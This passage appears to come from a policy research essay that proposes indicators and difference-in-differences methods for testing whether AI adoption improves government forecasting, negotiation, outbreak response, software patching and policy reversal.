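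*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and tries it on Microsoft's public documents. Such documents are better evidence of a company's policies than of their effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found little concrete evidence on whether measures to make societies more resilient to AI are effective.

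These proposals measure readiness for AI's dangers. To test whether AI improves decisions, researchers need to observe institutions dealing with real problems, preferably ones that come up often.

### Six indicators

| Part of competence | Indicator | Definition | Result that would count against the hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Accuracy of official forecasts | Average squared error of officials' probabilities | Public AI forecasts improve but official ones don't |
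| Seeing | Resistance to bad advice | Share of correct judgements officials keep after AI gives wrong advice | The share falls as officials use AI more |
| Agreeing | Time to negotiate and verify | Time from first talks to signature, and from signature to first inspection | Talks take as long as before, or quick agreements collapse more often |
| Acting | Time from warning to response | Share of disease outbreaks with a first response within seven days of notification | Detection gets faster but response doesn't |
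| Acting | Flaws fixed in time | Share of serious software flaws fixed before attackers use them | The share doesn't rise although AI finds and fixes more flaws |
| Acting | Reversal of failed policies | Share of policies found ineffective that a government changes within two years | Evaluations get cheaper and faster but the share doesn't rise |

One sign would be that officials' forecasts become more accurate, which can be measured by squared error. If an official gives an event a 70 percent chance, the squared error is 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Governments could score the forecasts in their intelligence reports and budgets, but many of these give no numerical probabilities, so there is no general baseline. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) comes closest to providing one. It scored 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts and found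 them very accurate, though analysts were less confident than their record justified. AI now forecasts about as well as professionals, so comparing its scores with officials' scores on the same questions would show whether officials were using the best forecasts available.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) proposes asking people for a judgement, giving them AI advice that the testers know is wrong, and then asking again. There is no baseline for officials, but a ministry could test its staff on old cases whose answers it knows.

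**Agreements.** The dates of treaties are public, but an average negotiating time would mean little because treaties differ so much. The New START nuclear treaty took about a year to negotiate, and inspections began a year after it was signed. The World Health Organization's pandemic agreement took almost three and a half years and left the rules for sharing virus samples and vaccines to a later annex. Negotiations that recur every year are easier to compare. For example, the US Congress passed all its regular spending bills on time for only four of the 49 fiscal years from 1977 to 2025.

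**Outbreaks.** Under the "7-1-7" target, health authorities should detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one day and complete their first response within another seven. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* (2026) compares 109 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases with 484 other outbreaks. Authorities detected 73 percent of the vaccine-preventable outbreaks in time, but completed the first response in time for only 39 percent of them, compared with 60 percent of the others. They had the vaccines but often had to wait for laboratory results or money. AI that only detected outbreaks faster would therefore leave the worst delay in place. More than 30 countries contribute voluntarily to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Global Data Dashboard*, so the countries with the worst delays may be missing.

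Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* tracked 52 prominent software flaws that attackers had used, and found that organisations were slower than attackers for 88 percent of them. This figure overstates the failure rate, because a flaw that everyone fixed before an attack would not be in the sample. Qualys also sells security software, so it may benefit from reporting a high figure.

Other measures show mixed trends. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day the flaws were published rose from 23.6 percent in 2024 to 29 percent in 2025. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that it fell back to 23.4 percent in the first half of 2026. But the median time from publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80, which is worse for defenders.

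**Failed policies.** Public auditors could provide the data. Legis1, a site that covers the US Congress, reports that by January 2026 federal agencies had implemented 77 percent of the recommendations the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had made five years earlier. This is only a rough baseline, because many recommendations concern management rather than failed policies, auditors may avoid recommending changes they expect an agency to refuse, and the agencies had five years to act, not two.

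### Quiet years, harder problems and gamed targets

The most important outcome is whether a catastrophe happens, but catastrophes are too rare to be a useful measure of progress. If the risk is 1 percent a year and AI halves it, the chance of 20 years without a catastrophe rises only from 82 to 90 percent. Twenty years without one would therefore be very weak evidence that AI had helped. Smaller events such as ordinary disease outbreaks provide far more data, though a society that handles them well may still fail in a much larger crisis.

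Problems can also get harder while people get better at solving them. VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* describes organisations handling 6.5 times as many critical flaws as in 2022, while the share still open after seven days rose from 56 to 63 percent. Defenders have fallen further behind even though they have become much more productive. For every 100 flaws in 2022, they would have closed 44 within a week and left 56 open. They would now face 650, close about 240, more than five times as many, and leave about 410 open.

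It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and see progress where there may be none. Rapid7, another security firm, counted 8,539 new serious flaws in one quarter, twice as many as a year earlier, while the number that attackers newly exploited stayed at roughly 40. The share exploited therefore halved, but people were not necessarily safer. Researchers can partly avoid both mistakes by giving the same problems to people with and without AI, or by repeating a standard emergency exercise every year.

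Once money or reputation depends on an indicator, people may improve the number without improving anything else. In 2021 the World Bank abandoned its *Doing Business* rankings after investigators found that staff had changed data in ways that raised China's position. The US Government Accountability Office found that the Department of Government Efficiency, a US cost-cutting body, took credit for savings that never happened (Robles, 2026). A health ministry could meet the seven-day target by reporting an outbreak only when it was ready to respond. Outside auditors should therefore check a random sample of cases, and each measure of speed should be paired with a measure of quality.

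### Comparing agencies with and without AI

Nobody can observe a world without AI, but researchers can compare agencies that use it with similar ones that don't, if they have data from before and after adoption. FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026) partly credits an automated system with cutting the average time to process US veterans' claims from 141 days to 81, but without a comparison group, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the system. The same is true of the gains that *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) reports at two Brazilian government offices, even though each office kept the same team.

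Suppose 20 regional health departments start using AI to read laboratory reports, plan responses and prepare requests for emergency money, while 20 similar departments don't. Researchers record the share of outbreaks that get a first response within seven days, for two years before adoption and two years after. These figures are invented:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments that adopt AI | 50% | 68% | +18 points |
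| Departments that don't | 52% | 62% | +10 points |

A press release might credit AI with all 18 points, but departments without it improved by 10, perhaps because of a new national budget. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two changes:

(68 − 50) − (62 − 52) = 8 points.

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have improved equally without AI. Researchers can check whether the groups improved equally in earlier years. *When Technology Changes Staffing Productivity* uses a version of the method to study how software that removes duplicate documents affected 35 US agencies' handling of public records requests.

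The assumption fails if well-run departments adopt AI first and would have improved faster anyway. Matching departments by size, workload and type of work helps. For federal agencies, researchers could also use a measure of how exposed an agency's jobs are to AI, like the one in *AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026). Choosing at random which departments get AI first would be better. British government evaluators already ask whether they can run a project as an experiment, according to *Understanding the evaluation's role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025).

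Researchers would also need many outbreaks. With 200 per group in each period, an estimated effect of 8 points would have a plausible range of about −6 to 22 points. To distinguish that effect from zero, they would need about 570 per group in each period, or roughly 2,300 in total, and more if outbreaks in the same department tend to have similar results. By comparison, the studies in Resolve to Save Lives' *7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in 5 countries* covered 1,680 outbreaks over 13 years.

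With enough data, an effect close to zero would count against the hope. A faster response would also count against it if infections didn't fall, or if departments responded faster by neglecting other diseases.

Even a clear benefit would not show that AI had made society safer overall. Suppose AI raises the share of outbreaks that get a timely response from 60 to 68 percent everywhere, but also helps people cause outbreaks, so that their number rises from 100 to 150 a year. Late responses would increase from 40 to 48 a year. Comparing departments would not reveal this increase because both groups would face the extra outbreaks, so researchers also have to track the total number of late responses.

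Departments without AI may soon be hard to find, so governments that want a fair comparison need to record departments' response times now and make some departments wait for AI. The delay will be harder to justify if early results suggest that AI saves lives.
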